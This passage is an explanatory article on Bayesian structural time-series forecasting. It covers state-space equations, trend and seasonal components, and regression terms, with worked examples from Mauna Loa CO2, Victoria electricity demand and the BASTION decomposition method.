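# Bayesian structural time-series models in probabilistic forecasting software

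## What a structural time-series model is

A structural time-series model represents a series of measurements as a sum of interpretable parts, usually a trend, a seasonal pattern, the effect of outside variables, and noise. The parts can change over time, each according to its own rule. In the Bayesian version, every unknown quantity has a probability distribution, so the forecast is also a distribution, which a user can use to find the probability that next month's figure will exceed some threshold. Businesses use these models to forecast demand or web traffic, economists use them to estimate figures that statistical offices publish late, and marketing analysts use them to estimate what sales would have been without an advertising campaign.

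The monthly record of carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii is a good first example because its two main features are easy to see. Charles David Keeling began the measurements in March 1958. According to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026), he found that the concentration peaks in May, falls during the northern growing season and rises again when plants die in the fall, and that it also climbs from year to year. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measured 432.3 parts per million (ppm) in May 2026, 1.8 ppm more than in May 2025. For July 2026, NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* gives 429.12 ppm, which is about 3 ppm lower than in May but 1.25 ppm higher than the 427.87 ppm of July 2025.

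A structural model separates these movements by writing the observation for month $t$ as

$$y_t = \mu_t + s_t + \beta' x_t + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the level, the slowly changing value of the series with the yearly cycle removed. The seasonal effect $s_t$ is positive in May and negative in early autumn. The vector $x_t$ holds explanatory variables, and the coefficients $\beta$ give the size of their effects. For carbon dioxide, one possible variable is the state of the tropical Pacific, since the Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026* links La Niña-like conditions to stronger natural carbon sinks. The last term, $\varepsilon_t$, is noise, the remaining variation from sources such as passing weather systems that affect a monthly average.

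The two yearly rises, 1.8 ppm for May and 1.25 ppm for July, differ by about half a part per million. Four readings are too few to tell whether growth has slowed, the seasonal pattern has shifted, or the difference is noise. Sixty-eight years of readings can at least show how much each component usually moves, which is what fitting the model estimates.

NOAA publishes a version of the series without the seasonal cycle. For each month, it averages seven neighboring yearly cycles and subtracts the result, treating the two ends of the record differently. A structural model replaces that fixed number of cycles with a variance estimated from the data. Each part of the model also has a rule for moving forward in time, so the decomposition can continue past the last observation as a forecast. Moore and Burnim (2019), in *Structural Time Series modeling in TensorFlow Probability*, fitted a trend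 and a twelve-month seasonal pattern to the Mauna Loa series. Their average forecast was slightly below the true values because growth was accelerating, but the true values stayed inside the 95% interval.

The sum can include other terms. *Introduction to state space time series analysis* (Durbin, 2004) models the monthly number of car drivers killed or seriously injured on British roads from 1969 to 1984, and includes a separate term for the seat belt law of February 1983, after which the numbers dropped suddenly. The model uses logarithms of the counts. This is common when seasonal swings grow as the series rises, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities.

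### The two equations

The sum describes how the parts make up one observation, but a forecaster also needs to know how this month's parts become next month's. Statisticians collect all the unobserved quantities at time $t$ into one vector, the state $\alpha_t$, and write the model in state-space form, as a pair of equations:

$$y_t = Z_t'\alpha_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

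$$\alpha_{t+1} = T_t\alpha_t + R_t\eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0,Q_t)$$

The first is the observation equation and the second is the state equation; $N(0,\sigma^2)$ is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015) give the dimensions of every symbol in the general case in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*. For the carbon dioxide series without the regression, the state could have 13 entries: the level, a slope $\delta_t$ (the expected change in the level over the next month) and the eleven most recent seasonal effects. The state doesn't need a twelfth seasonal effect because any twelve in a row must sum to zero on average.

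| Symbol | Meaning | In the carbon dioxide example |
|---|---|---|
| $y_t$ | the observation | one number |
| $\alpha_t$ | the state | 13 numbers |
| $Z_t$ | weights that turn the state into an expected observation | 1 for the level, 1 for the current seasonal effect, 0 elsewhere |
| $\varepsilon_t$ | observation noise | one number |
| $T_t$ | transition matrix: where the state would go without new shocks | 13 × 13 |
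| $\eta_t$ | new shocks to the state | 3 numbers: level, slope, season |
| $R_t$ | matrix that sends each shock to its entry in the state | 13 × 3, all zeros and ones |
| $Q_t$ | variances and covariances of the shocks | 3 × 3 |

$R_t$ is needed because ten of the thirteen entries are just last month's seasonal effects moved down one place, with no random shock added. The top left corner of $T_t$, which handles level and slope, has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so before shocks the new level is the old level plus the slope, and the new slope is the old slope. Scott, in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, notes that these arrays often contain only zeros and ones. A distribution for the first state completes the model.

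Adding a component to the model lengthens the state vector and places a new block on the diagonal of $T_t$. The entries outside the diagonal blocks are zero, so the trend and the season do not feed into each other. Modelers usually also assume that the shocks to different components are independent. This is a substantive assumption, but it is convenient because the analyst can choose a trend and a seasonal pattern separately and let the software assemble the matrices.

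Throughout, $\mu$ denotes the level, $\delta$ the slope, $s$ a seasonal effect, $\beta$ the regression coefficients, $\sigma^2$ the observation variance and $\tau^2$ the variance of the shocks to the level. The letter $\theta$ stands for all the fixed unknowns together, meaning the variances and any constant coefficients.

### The smallest case

Without slope, season and explanatory variables, what remains is the local level model, a level that follows a random walk under a layer of noise:

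$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

All the matrices shrink to the number 1. Two variances are left, and the forecast depends on their ratio.

If $\tau^2 = 0$, the level never moves, so every observation measures the same constant equally well and the best forecast of the next value is the average of all past data. If instead $\sigma^2 = 0$, the observations are the level itself, which wanders with no tendency to return, so the best forecast is the last value and earlier values don't improve it. When both variances are positive, as Scott explains, the best forecast is exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which the weights shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past.

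The weights are easy to calculate. Write $q = \tau^2/\sigma^2$. In a long series the most recent observation gets the weight

$$K = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{q^2+4q}-q\right),$$

the one before it $K(1-K)$, the one before that $K(1-K)^2$, and so on. If the two variances are equal, $K$ is about 0.62 and the last three observations carry roughly 94% of the weight. If the level's variance is a hundredth of the noise variance, $K$ is about 0.10, and the forecast draws on several dozen past values. So the question "how much history should the forecast use?" becomes a question about two variances, which the data can help to answer.

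### Prior, posterior and forecast

Nobody knows $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ in advance. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution $p(\theta)$, which states how plausible different parameter values are before the data come in. A modeler might hold, for instance, that the monthly shocks to the level are probably small compared with the swings of the whole series. The model then supplies $p(y \mid \theta)$, the probability density of the observed series under given parameter values. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

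$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The result is the posterior distribution, which describes which parameter values are plausible after seeing the data. Compared with the prior, it gives less probability to values of $\tau^2$ that would have made the observed series very unlikely and more to values that fit it. The prior matters little for most parameters when the series is long, but it can matter a great deal with three years of monthly data, especially for variances.

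A forecaster wants to know about future values $\tilde y$ more than about $\theta$. The posterior predictive distribution gives their probabilities after averaging over everything unknown, here the parameters and the last state $\alpha_n$:

$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \iint p(\tilde y \mid \alpha_n,\theta)\; p(\alpha_n,\theta \mid y)\; d\alpha_n\, d\theta .$$

The integral rarely has a closed form, so programs compute it by simulation. They draw one set of parameters and one present state from the posterior, run the two equations forward with new random shocks and noise, and store the path. After several thousand repetitions, the stored paths are a sample of possible futures, and the middle 95% of their values at any date forms a 95% prediction interval.

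The paths also preserve the correlation between months. Brodersen and colleagues stress that the posterior predictive distribution is a joint distribution over all future points, which matters when forecasting a total. To forecast a year's sales, the analyst sums the twelve months along each path and looks at the spread of the sums. The analyst can't get this spread from twelve separate monthly intervals, because a path that is high in June tends to be high in July.

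Three sources of uncertainty go into the width of such a forecast. In the local level model they are easy to tell apart. For known parameters the variance of the forecast $h$ steps ahead is

$$P + h\tau^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where $P$ is the variance of the present level given the data. The term $P$ is uncertainty about the present state: even today the true level hides behind noise. The other two terms are future noise, made up of $h$ further shocks to the level and one new observation error. Take $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.1$. Then $P$ is about 0.27, the variance is 1.37 one month ahead and 2.47 twelve months ahead, and the 95% interval for a year from now is the central forecast plus or minus 3.1.

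The formula omits the third source, uncertainty about the parameters, because it treats $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ as known. If $\tau^2$ were 0.3, the twelve-month interval would be plus or minus 4.4, but a short series may not contain enough data to distinguish 0.3 from 0.1. A program that puts a single estimate of $\tau^2$ in the formula reports one interval or the other, depending on that uncertain estimate. The Bayesian forecast instead averages the forecast distributions for different values of $\tau^2$, weighting each by the posterior probability of that value. This is most of what the Bayesian treatment adds to forecasting with a structural model, since the states have probability distributions in the non-Bayesian version too.

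*Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter in the user's guide to Stan, a widely used statistical language, divides uncertainty into aleatoric (noise in new data) and epistemic (ignorance of the unknowns). In a structural model, epistemic uncertainty covers both the state and the parameters. More years of data reduce uncertainty about parameters such as the variances, but some uncertainty about the current level, which is part of the state, remains as long as the level keeps moving.

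Drawing from the posterior used to require a hand-derived algorithm for each family of models. In a probabilistic programming framework, such as Stan, PyMC or TensorFlow Probability, the user writes a short program that declares the unknowns, their priors and the distribution of the data, and general-purpose algorithms do the inference. To give the noise heavier tails, the user changes one line and runs the program again. One of Stan's examples, a model for counts, uses one line each for the prior on the average rate, the distribution of the observed counts and the generation of a new count for prediction. Methods Bites, a methods blog at the University of Mannheim, lists the algorithms that Stan can apply: Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws dependent samples from the posterior; variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to it; and optimization.

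### Origins and names

Bayesian statisticians and econometricians developed these models in parallel. The lecture notes *Time series and dynamic linear models* (2009) trace the Bayesian approach to forecasting to a 1976 paper by Harrison and Stevens, who built it on what they called the dynamic linear model. West and Harrison turned that work into a textbook, *Bayesian forecasting and dynamic models* (1989). In econometrics, the standard reference became Harvey's *Forecasting, Structural Time Series Models and the Kalman Filter* (1990). Harvey contrasted structural models with ARIMA models, the dominant method of the time, which remove trend and season by taking differences between observations and then model what is left. Structural models keep the trend and season as explicit parts that a reader can interpret. The Kalman filter, a step-by-step calculation of the state's distribution, came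 from control engineering.

Durbin strongly preferred the state-space approach to ARIMA, saying it handles missing observations, calendar effects and changing coefficients more easily. He had just co-written a book on state-space methods, and his judgment is about convenience and interpretation more than accuracy. The two classes also overlap, since any ARIMA model can be written in state-space form.

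Much of the approach used in today's software was developed at Google. In *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series*, Scott and Varian (2013) set out to estimate current economic figures from search data. They had more candidate predictors than observations, with 151 categories of search queries for 100 months of consumer sentiment. They therefore combined a structural model with a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each regression coefficient a positive probability of being exactly zero, and named the system Bayesian Structural Time Series. Scott made it available to others in the R package bsts. Brodersen and colleagues used the same class of models in the CausalImpact package, which estimates the effect of interventions such as advertising campaigns. In March 2019, Moore and Burnim announced a module for structural time series in TensorFlow Probability, which uses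 variational inference and a gradient-based form of MCMC instead of a sampler designed only for these models.

Because of this history, nearly the same model goes by several names. Economists often call it an "unobserved components model", and the Python library statsmodels uses that name for its class. Followers of West and Harrison usually say "dynamic linear model", which strictly covers every linear state-space model with normal errors, including those whose states have no everyday interpretation. "State-space model" is broader still and includes nonlinear systems. "Structural" means that the components have a direct interpretation, as in *Forecasting with Unobserved Components Time Series Models* (Harvey, 2006). It does not imply that the equations describe causes. Notation also differs, and texts on dynamic linear models commonly write $\theta_t$ for the state, $F_t$ for the observation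 weights and $G_t$ for the transition matrix, so a reader who moves between the two literatures should check whether $\theta$ means the parameters or the state.

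## Choosing the trend and the seasonal pattern

The local level model forecasts a flat line, even when the series has been climbing steeply. That is wrong for carbon dioxide, which rises every year, so the modeler needs a trend with a slope. The choice among the several available trends hardly affects next month's forecast, but it can change the width of the forecast interval four years ahead by a factor of ten or more.

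### Trends with a direction

The local linear trend gives the level a slope and lets both wander:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \delta_t + \eta_{0,t}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \eta_{1,t}.$$

The shocks $\eta_{0,t}$ to the level have variance $\tau^2$, as before, and the shocks $\eta_{1,t}$ to the slope have variance $\sigma_\delta^2$. The central forecast is a straight line from the present level at the present slope. If $\sigma_\delta^2 = 0$, the slope is constant and the level is a random walk with drift. If $\tau^2$ is also zero, the trend is an ordinary regression line. If only $\tau^2$ is zero, the trend is a smooth curve that bends slowly. Scott recommends the local linear trend when a series has a trend and the forecast should continue its recent direction, but warns that the extra flexibility makes the forecast more volatile.

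A slope that follows a random walk has no normal value to return to. The semilocal linear trend supplies one. It keeps the equation for the level and changes the one for the slope:

$$\delta_{t+1} = D + \rho\,(\delta_t - D) + \eta_{1,t}, \qquad |\rho| < 1.$$

$D$ is the long-run slope, and $\rho$ sets how quickly the current slope returns to it. If $\rho = 0.9$, an unusually steep slope loses half of its excess over $D$ in six or seven steps. This trend suits long horizons if the series has a stable long-run rate of growth.

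Some series have no trend at all and only stray for a while from a fixed value. A stationary autoregressive component describes them:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho\, x_t + \eta_t, \qquad |\rho| < 1.$$

An autoregressive component's forecast decays toward zero, so the model needs a constant to set the value that the series returns to. Scott (2025), in *Bayesian Structural Time Series*, the manual of the R package bsts, advises against adding such a constant to a model that already has a local level or a local linear trend, because the data can't separate the constant from the trend's starting value. Modelers also commonly add an autoregressive component to other components to capture slow variation that they leave unexplained. It can depend on several past values, and bsts can select the useful ones. For slower swings such as business cycles, PyMC's *Structural Components* lists a separate cycle component.

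### How uncertainty grows with the horizon

Suppose a forecaster knows the parameters and the present state exactly, so that only future noise remains. In the local level model, the forecast variance then loses its term $P$ for the present level and is

$$\sigma^2 + h\tau^2.$$

In the local linear trend a slope shock does more damage, because it changes the level at every later step. The first shock to the slope enters the level $h-1$ times before the target date, the next one $h-2$ times, and so on down to the last one that matters, which enters once. Variances scale with the square of these multiples, and the squares from 1 to $(h-1)^2$ add up to $(h-1)h(2h-1)/6$. The forecast variance is therefore

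$$\sigma^2 + h\tau^2 + \sigma_\delta^2\,\frac{(h-1)\,h\,(2h-1)}{6}.$$

The last term grows roughly with the cube of the horizon. Even when $\sigma_\delta^2$ is only 0.01, the term is 5.06 at 12 steps ahead and 357.2 at 48. Uncertainty about the current slope also adds that slope's variance, multiplied by $h^2$, to the forecast variance.

In the semilocal trend each slope shock fades, so its total effect on the level can never exceed $1/(1-\rho)$ times its size. The slope term becomes

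$$\sigma_\delta^2 \sum_{m=1}^{h-1}\left(\frac{1-\rho^m}{1-\rho}\right)^2,$$

and at long horizons it grows by a nearly constant amount per step, like the variance of a random walk. For the stationary component, the variance from future shocks is $\tau^2(1-\rho^{2h})/(1-\rho^2)$, which levels off at $\tau^2/(1-\rho^2)$.

The table gives the values of these formulas for $\sigma^2 = 1$, $\tau^2 = 0.1$, $\sigma_\delta^2 = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.9$. All four one-step-ahead variances are 1.1.

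| Trend | Variance at $h = 12$ | Variance at $h = 48$ | 95% interval at $h = 48$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary autoregressive | 1.48 | 1.53 | ± 2.4 |
| Local level | 2.20 | 5.80 | ± 4.7 |
| Semilocal linear trend | 4.69 | 39.2 | ± 12.3 |
| Local linear trend | 7.26 | 363.0 | ± 37.3 |

The row for the semilocal trend understates the uncertainty a little, because the calculation treats $D$ as known. In practice the modeler estimates $D$ from the same record, and any error in that estimate accumulates at every step. With a few years of data, this error may account for much of the long-range uncertainty.

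A fitted model shows the same pattern. TensorFlow's *Structural Time Series Modeling Case Studies* fits a local linear trend and twelve seasonal effects to the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record from January 1966, and holds back the last ten years, up to October 2022, to compare with the forecast. The estimated standard deviation of the monthly shocks is 0.180 ppm for the level and 0.0094 ppm for the slope. The level shocks contribute more to the forecast variance for about the first three years, but at 120 months the level shocks contribute 3.9 ppm² and the slope shocks 50.3 ppm². Excluding seasonal effects, the 95% interval is then about ±14 ppm. The concentration rose by 24 ppm over those ten years.

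A semilocal trend would have given a narrower interval here, but probably in the wrong place. The concentration rose by an average of 1.59 ppm a year between October 1966 and October 2012, and by 2.42 ppm a year over the next ten years. If the forecast slope had returned quickly to the earlier average, the central forecast would have ended about 8 ppm too low. When growth is accelerating, the wide interval from a local linear trend better reflects the uncertainty.

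For share prices, by contrast, the semilocal trend seems the better choice. Scott fitted both trends to five years of daily closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and forecast the next 360 days. The central forecasts were similar, but the local linear trend gave implausibly wide intervals and a small probability that the index would close near zero within the year. The semilocal trend gave much narrower intervals, closer to the index's variation over those five years. Scott judged the intervals by their plausibility and did not compare them with later prices, so the example is good evidence against the local linear trend at this horizon but weaker evidence that the semilocal intervals had the right width. Taking logarithms would have ruled out negative prices, but the variance under the local linear trend would still have grown with the cube of the horizon.

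All of these trends also assume normal shocks, which make a sudden large jump very unlikely. The bsts package has a version of the local linear trend whose shocks follow Student's $t$ distribution, in which large values are more probable. Scott suggests it for short-term forecasts of series that occasionally jump to a new level. Heavy tails in the observation noise instead let the model treat a single strange reading as an outlier and leave the level where it was. If a series contains many outliers, this can narrow the forecast interval, because the outliers no longer inflate the variance for the whole series.

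### Seasonal effects

A seasonal component with $S$ seasons needs a rule that fixes its average. Without one, the modeler could add 5 to every seasonal effect, subtract 5 from the level and get exactly the same fit. The usual rule makes the effects sum to zero over a cycle:

$$s_{t+1} = -\sum_{j=0}^{S-2} s_{t-j} + \eta_{s,t}.$$

If the last three seasonal effects in quarterly data are −3, 1 and 4, the next effect is −2 plus a shock. As in the carbon dioxide example, the state holds only the latest $S-1$ effects.

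The variance $\sigma_s^2$ of the shocks determines whether the seasonal pattern is fixed or evolves. At zero, the same effects return in every cycle, as in a regression with one indicator per season. When the variance is positive, the effects over a cycle sum to zero only on average. Subtracting the equation for one step from the equation for the next gives $s_{t+1} - s_{t+1-S} = \eta_{s,t} - \eta_{s,t-1}$. The year-to-year change in a given month's effect therefore has variance $2\sigma_s^2$, and a forecast five years ahead carries about $10\sigma_s^2$ of extra variance from the season. An evolving pattern makes sense when habits or technology change, such as when air conditioning shifts electricity demand from winter to summer. In a short record, a fixed pattern is often safer because each month's effect appears only once a year, so the data have little power to detect a change.

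The alternative is to build the cycle from waves. A pair of states $\gamma_j$ and $\gamma^*_j$ rotates through the angle $\lambda_j = 2\pi j/S$ at each step:

$$\gamma_{j,t+1} = \gamma_{j,t}\cos\lambda_j + \gamma^*_{j,t}\sin\lambda_j + \omega_{j,t},$$

$$\gamma^*_{j,t+1} = -\gamma_{j,t}\sin\lambda_j + \gamma^*_{j,t}\cos\lambda_j + \omega^*_{j,t}.$$

The seasonal effect is the sum of the $\gamma_j$. The pair with $j=1$ completes one wave per cycle, the pair with $j=2$ completes two, and the small shocks $\omega$ let the height and timing of each wave drift. Three pairs describe a smooth yearly cycle in monthly data with six states instead of eleven. Sharp features, such as a December peak in toy sales, need more pairs, and including every pair brings the number of states back to eleven.

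Sine and cosine terms also handle cycles that don't contain a whole number of steps. Scott and Varian used 52 seasons for weekly unemployment claims and accepted a small error, since a year is about 52.18 weeks. The mismatch is a little over a day per year, which does little harm in a short record but adds up to a full week after six years. With these terms, the analyst can set the period to 52.18.

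### Several cycles at once, and holidays

Hourly data usually have a daily and a weekly cycle, and the number of states depends heavily on how the modeler combines them.

| Seasonal specification for hourly data | States |
|---|---|
| One cycle of 168 hours | 167 |
| 24 hours of the day plus 7 days of the week | 23 + 6 = 29 |
| Four daily and three weekly sine-cosine pairs | 8 + 6 = 14 |

A single cycle of 168 hours allows a different daily profile for each day of the week, but each of the 168 effects gets only one observation a week. Adding an hour-of-day effect to a day-of-week effect uses the data far more efficiently, but it assumes that a weekend lowers demand by the same amount at 7 a.m. as at midnight. The day effect must then stay constant for 24 steps at a time, which users can specify in both bsts and TensorFlow Probability. Wave pairs give the smallest state but smooth out the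 drop between Friday and Saturday.

A yearly pattern in daily data needs 364 states if each day has its own effect. bsts offers a yearly cycle with one effect per month, which needs only 11 states but jumps on the first day of each month. Having fewer states reduces computation and leaves fewer quantities to estimate from limited data.

Holidays need their own component because some, such as Easter and Thanksgiving, fall on different dates each year. In bsts, the user gives each holiday a window of days, such as the day before through the day after, and the state includes one effect for each day in the window. Each effect changes only when its day occurs, once a year, so five years of data contain only five observations of it. The current package also has a hierarchical regression model that shares information among holidays. This helps most when the record is short and the holidays have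 broadly similar effects.

### Electricity demand in Victoria

Hourly electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria brings most of these choices together. Moore and Burnim modeled the first weeks of 2014, in the southern summer, as a sum of four components:

- an hour-of-day effect with 24 seasons;
- a day-of-week effect with 7 seasons, each lasting 24 hours;
- a linear effect of temperature;
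- an autoregressive residual that depends on its value one hour earlier.

In the sum-to-zero form, the state has 23 + 6 + 1 = 30 entries. The fixed temperature coefficient doesn't need an entry. The model has no level that follows a random walk. Moore and Burnim considered a random walk for the residual but chose the autoregressive component because its variance stays bounded.

The choice between an autoregressive residual and a random walk strongly affects forecast uncertainty in TensorFlow's *Structural Time Series Modeling Case Studies*, which trains the model on six weeks of data and forecasts the next two. The fitted autoregressive coefficient is 0.987, so a departure from the usual pattern shrinks by half in a little over two days. The hourly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.142 gigawatts (GW), which implies a long-run standard deviation of about 0.89 GW for the residual. A random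 walk with the same shocks would have reached a standard deviation of 2.6 GW by the end of the forecast, in a series that ranged from about 3 to 9 GW.

Software can plot each component's contribution separately. For Victoria, the plots show a large hour-of-day effect, a much smaller day-of-week effect with the lowest demand on weekends, and a sizable temperature effect. The uncertainty in all three is fairly small, and most of the forecast uncertainty comes from the autoregressive residual. The hour-of-day pattern hardly changed during the six weeks, as its shocks have an estimated standard deviation of only 0.002 GW.

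Moore and Burnim also noticed in the decomposition that some spikes in temperature coincided with spikes in the residual, which should not happen if the temperature component captures the full effect of temperature. At 4 p.m. on Thursday, January 16, during a heat wave, the temperature was about 40 °C and demand was 9.3 GW. At the same hour on Wednesday, January 22, it was about 23 °C and demand was 5.3 GW. The fitted temperature effect is 0.066 GW per degree, so the 17-degree difference explains only 1.1 GW of the 4 GW difference in demand, and most of the rest ends up in the residual. A straight line can't describe the effect of air conditioning on demand, because people switch it on only above a certain temperature. The heat wave has probably also inflated the estimated size of the residual's shocks, which would widen the intervals in mild weeks.

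The model also has no holiday component. Monday, January 27, was the public holiday for Australia Day, and demand at 7 a.m. was 3.7 GW, compared with 5.1 GW at the same time the previous Monday. The model treats the day as an ordinary Monday, so the holiday's effect on demand also ends up in the residual.

The Victoria forecast also had the advantage of using the recorded temperatures for the two weeks it covered. A utility would have to use a weather forecast, and errors in that forecast would widen the intervals.

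### Additive or multiplicative seasons

Everything so far adds the season to the level, which is appropriate when the seasonal swing keeps the same size in the units of the data. Sales and passenger numbers often behave differently. If an airline carries twice as many passengers as ten years ago, its summer peak has usually doubled as well. Taking logarithms turns this multiplicative pattern into an additive one:

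$$\log y_t = \mu_t + s_t + \varepsilon_t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y_t = e^{\mu_t}\, e^{s_t}\, e^{\varepsilon_t}.$$

On the log scale, a seasonal effect of 0.2 means that the month is about 22% above the level, whatever the level is, and the slope is a growth rate. The examples in the bsts manual fit a local linear trend and twelve seasons to the logarithms of the classic monthly series of airline passengers.

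A quick way to choose between an additive and a multiplicative season is to compare the size of the seasonal swing early and late in the record. At Mauna Loa, the CO2 concentration fell by 6.0 ppm from May to October in both 1966 and 2020, although the average level was 29% higher in 2020. The upward trend is steeper now and offsets more of the autumn decline, so the seasonal swing itself has grown somewhat, but by much less than 29%. An additive season is therefore the better approximation for this series.

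Taking logarithms makes the seasonal pattern, the noise and the effects of any explanatory variables proportional to the level. Series with zeros need some other treatment, such as a model for counts. To convert the forecast back, the user should exponentiate every simulated path before computing summaries, because exponentiating the average log forecast gives the median of the original quantity, not its mean. If the forecast variance on the log scale is $v$, the mean is $e^{v/2}$ times the median. The mean is therefore 2% above the median when $v = 0.04$ and 65% above it when $v = 1$, which a local linear trend can easily reach at a long horizon. At that variance, a budget based on the mean would depend mostly on a few extreme paths.

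### Telling trend and season apart

If a year of monthly readings climbs steadily from 1 in January to 12 in December, a slope of 1 with no seasonal pattern fits them perfectly. So does a flat level of 6.5 with seasonal effects that run from −5.5 in January to +5.5 in December. The first decomposition predicts 13 for the next January, and the second predicts 1. The readings don't favor either one, so a Bayesian forecast depends on the priors until the next January reading, which would largely show which decomposition is right.

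Two full cycles are thus the minimum, and they provide little information when the data are noisy. Two years of data repeat each month only once, so if the seasonal pattern may change, the modeler can't tell whether a difference between two Januaries came from the trend, the season or the noise. The total forecast a few months ahead can still be good, but the separate components are less reliable, so it helps to check the width of the trend's interval before reading a turning point into it.

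Whether a decomposition has a unique answer is also a mathematical question, which more data doesn't resolve. In *BASTION*, Cho and Matteson (2026) work out when the answer is unique by treating the problem as a least-squares fit with one penalty for bends in the trend and another for irregularity in the season. If neither penalty applies to some pattern, the two components become confused, because the fit can move that pattern from one to the other without increasing either penalty. With a single sum-to-zero season, the decomposition is unique, because a straight line has no bends but doesn't sum to zero over every cycle. If the seasonal penalty applies only to changes from one cycle to the next, neither penalty applies to a constant, so the average of the seasonal effects is arbitrary.

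Using several cycles creates a bigger problem when a pattern can belong to more than one of them. Any profile that repeats every day also repeats every week, so a model with a 24-hour cycle and an unrestricted 168-hour cycle can shift the whole daily profile between the two. The Victoria model avoids this ambiguity because its day-of-week effect is constant within each day and its hour-of-day effect sums to zero over the day, and only a pattern of all zeros satisfies both conditions. Cho and Matteson's more general remedy is to penalize roughness within each seasonal pattern as well as changes between cycles.

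In a Bayesian model, the penalties correspond to priors, and proper priors always produce some split between the trend and the seasonal pattern, even where the data don't determine one. Software will then return a clean-looking plot of the components without any warning. Comparing the components under two different priors is a simple way to check whether the split comes from the data.

### Sudden breaks and changing noise

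In March 2020 international air travel collapsed within weeks. A local linear trend with normal shocks handles such a break badly, because its slope shocks have the same variance at every date. If that variance is small, the fitted trend turns the collapse into a gradual decline. If it is large enough to follow the collapse, the trend also follows the noise in ordinary months, and the forecast intervals become very wide.

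BASTION, the method and R package that Cho and Matteson released in January 2026, gives the change in the trend at each date its own variance. The prior multiplies an overall scale, which pulls all the changes toward zero, by a separate scale for each date, which can occasionally be very large. The trend is therefore usually smooth but can still turn abruptly. BASTION also adds a term for isolated outliers and lets the variance of the remaining noise change over time. The Student's $t$ trend in bsts is based on a similar idea, but BASTION's prior pulls small changes toward zero more strongly and also applies to the seasonal components.

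Cho and Matteson compared it with three established decomposition methods, TBATS, MSTL and STR, on four kinds of simulated series, each with 500 observations and 1,000 replications. The table gives the mean squared error for trend and season combined.

| Simulated series | BASTION | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Trend with breaks, two smooth cycles | 0.38 | 10.83 (STR) |
| Straight trend, season with jumps | 0.39 | 0.70 (STR) |
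| Curved trend, changing noise | 0.44 | 0.71 (STR) |
| Breaks, jumps, changing noise and outliers | 2.88 | 11.43 (MSTL) |

The gain is very large where the trend breaks and moderate elsewhere. For the curved trend alone, STR was slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.27 against BASTION's 0.29. The simulations contain exactly the features that BASTION models and its competitors mostly don't, so they show how well it can perform when those features are present. None of the competitors was a Bayesian structural model with heavy-tailed shocks, which would have been a closer comparison.

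BASTION's 95% intervals had better coverage, the share of true values inside the interval, than STR's throughout, but not quite as good as the paper claims. Cho and Matteson write that coverage stayed above 95% for every component, but in their results it was 92.9% and 93.9% for the trend in the two designs with changing noise. For trend and season combined, coverage was between 98.1% and 99.8%, so those intervals were wider than necessary. STR's error was far more serious, since its trend intervals contained the true value only 62% to 81% of the time.

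Plots of real data show the differences. In monthly US international air traffic from 2003 to 2023, BASTION's trend drops sharply in early 2020 and is smooth before and after, while MSTL and STR spread the drop over a longer period and TBATS captures a sharp drop but has a noisy trend. In nine years of daily electricity demand in New York State, BASTION and MSTL both find a dip of about 30 days around the turn of the year, when many businesses slow down. BASTION also estimates that the noise is larger in summer and winter than in spring and fall, which a grid operator could use to decide when to hold more reserve capacity.

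It is still unclear whether any of this improves forecasts, and Cho and Matteson leave the question to future work. A method that recognizes the 2020 collapse as a break describes the past better and gives the next forecast a better starting level. It can't predict when the next break will come, and allowing for another break of that size would require wider forecast intervals.

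## Adding explanatory variables

A trend adapts to a sudden change only after the change appears in the data. An outside variable that moves with the target can improve the forecast sooner if its values are available earlier. The term $\beta'x_t$ adds such variables, often called predictors, to the model. Most packages need only one line of code for this, but either the trend or the predictors can then account for the same movements in the target.

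### Fixed or changing coefficients

In a static regression the coefficients stay constant, so they belong to $\theta$. The regression adds at most one entry to the state, however many predictors there are. Scott and Varian fix that entry at 1 and put the sum $\beta'x_t$ in the matching entry of $Z_t$. Keeping the state short saves time because the work in each step of the Kalman filter grows with the square of the state's length.

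A dynamic regression makes each coefficient part of the state, usually as a random walk:

$$\beta_{j,t+1} = \beta_{j,t} + \eta_{\beta,t}, \qquad \eta_{\beta,t} \sim N(0,\sigma_\beta^2).$$

A utility might let a coefficient change over time if a hot day adds more to electricity demand each year as households install air conditioning. But for a predictor with the value $x$, future shocks to its coefficient add $h\sigma_\beta^2x^2$ to the forecast variance $h$ steps ahead, and each changing coefficient usually adds another variance to estimate. Scott and Varian therefore advise letting only a few coefficients change, particularly in small samples.

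With static coefficients, the share that the predictors explain depends heavily on how freely the trend can move. In a local level model with one predictor, the change from one observation to the next is

$$y_{t+1}-y_t = \beta\,(x_{t+1}-x_t) + \eta_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} - \varepsilon_t .$$

If the observation noise is negligible, only changes in $x$ provide information about $\beta$, and the standard error of its estimate is $\tau/\sqrt{\sum(x_{t+1}-x_t)^2}$. For example, if $\tau = 0.1$ and two predictors go from 0 to 1 over 100 steps, one climbing evenly and the other jumping in a single step, the standard error is 1.0 for the slow predictor and 0.1 for the sudden one. With a constant level and observation noise of standard deviation 0.1, it would be about 0.03 for the slow predictor. A moving level can produce a similar slow climb by itself, so the data contain very little evidence about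 the slow predictor's coefficient.

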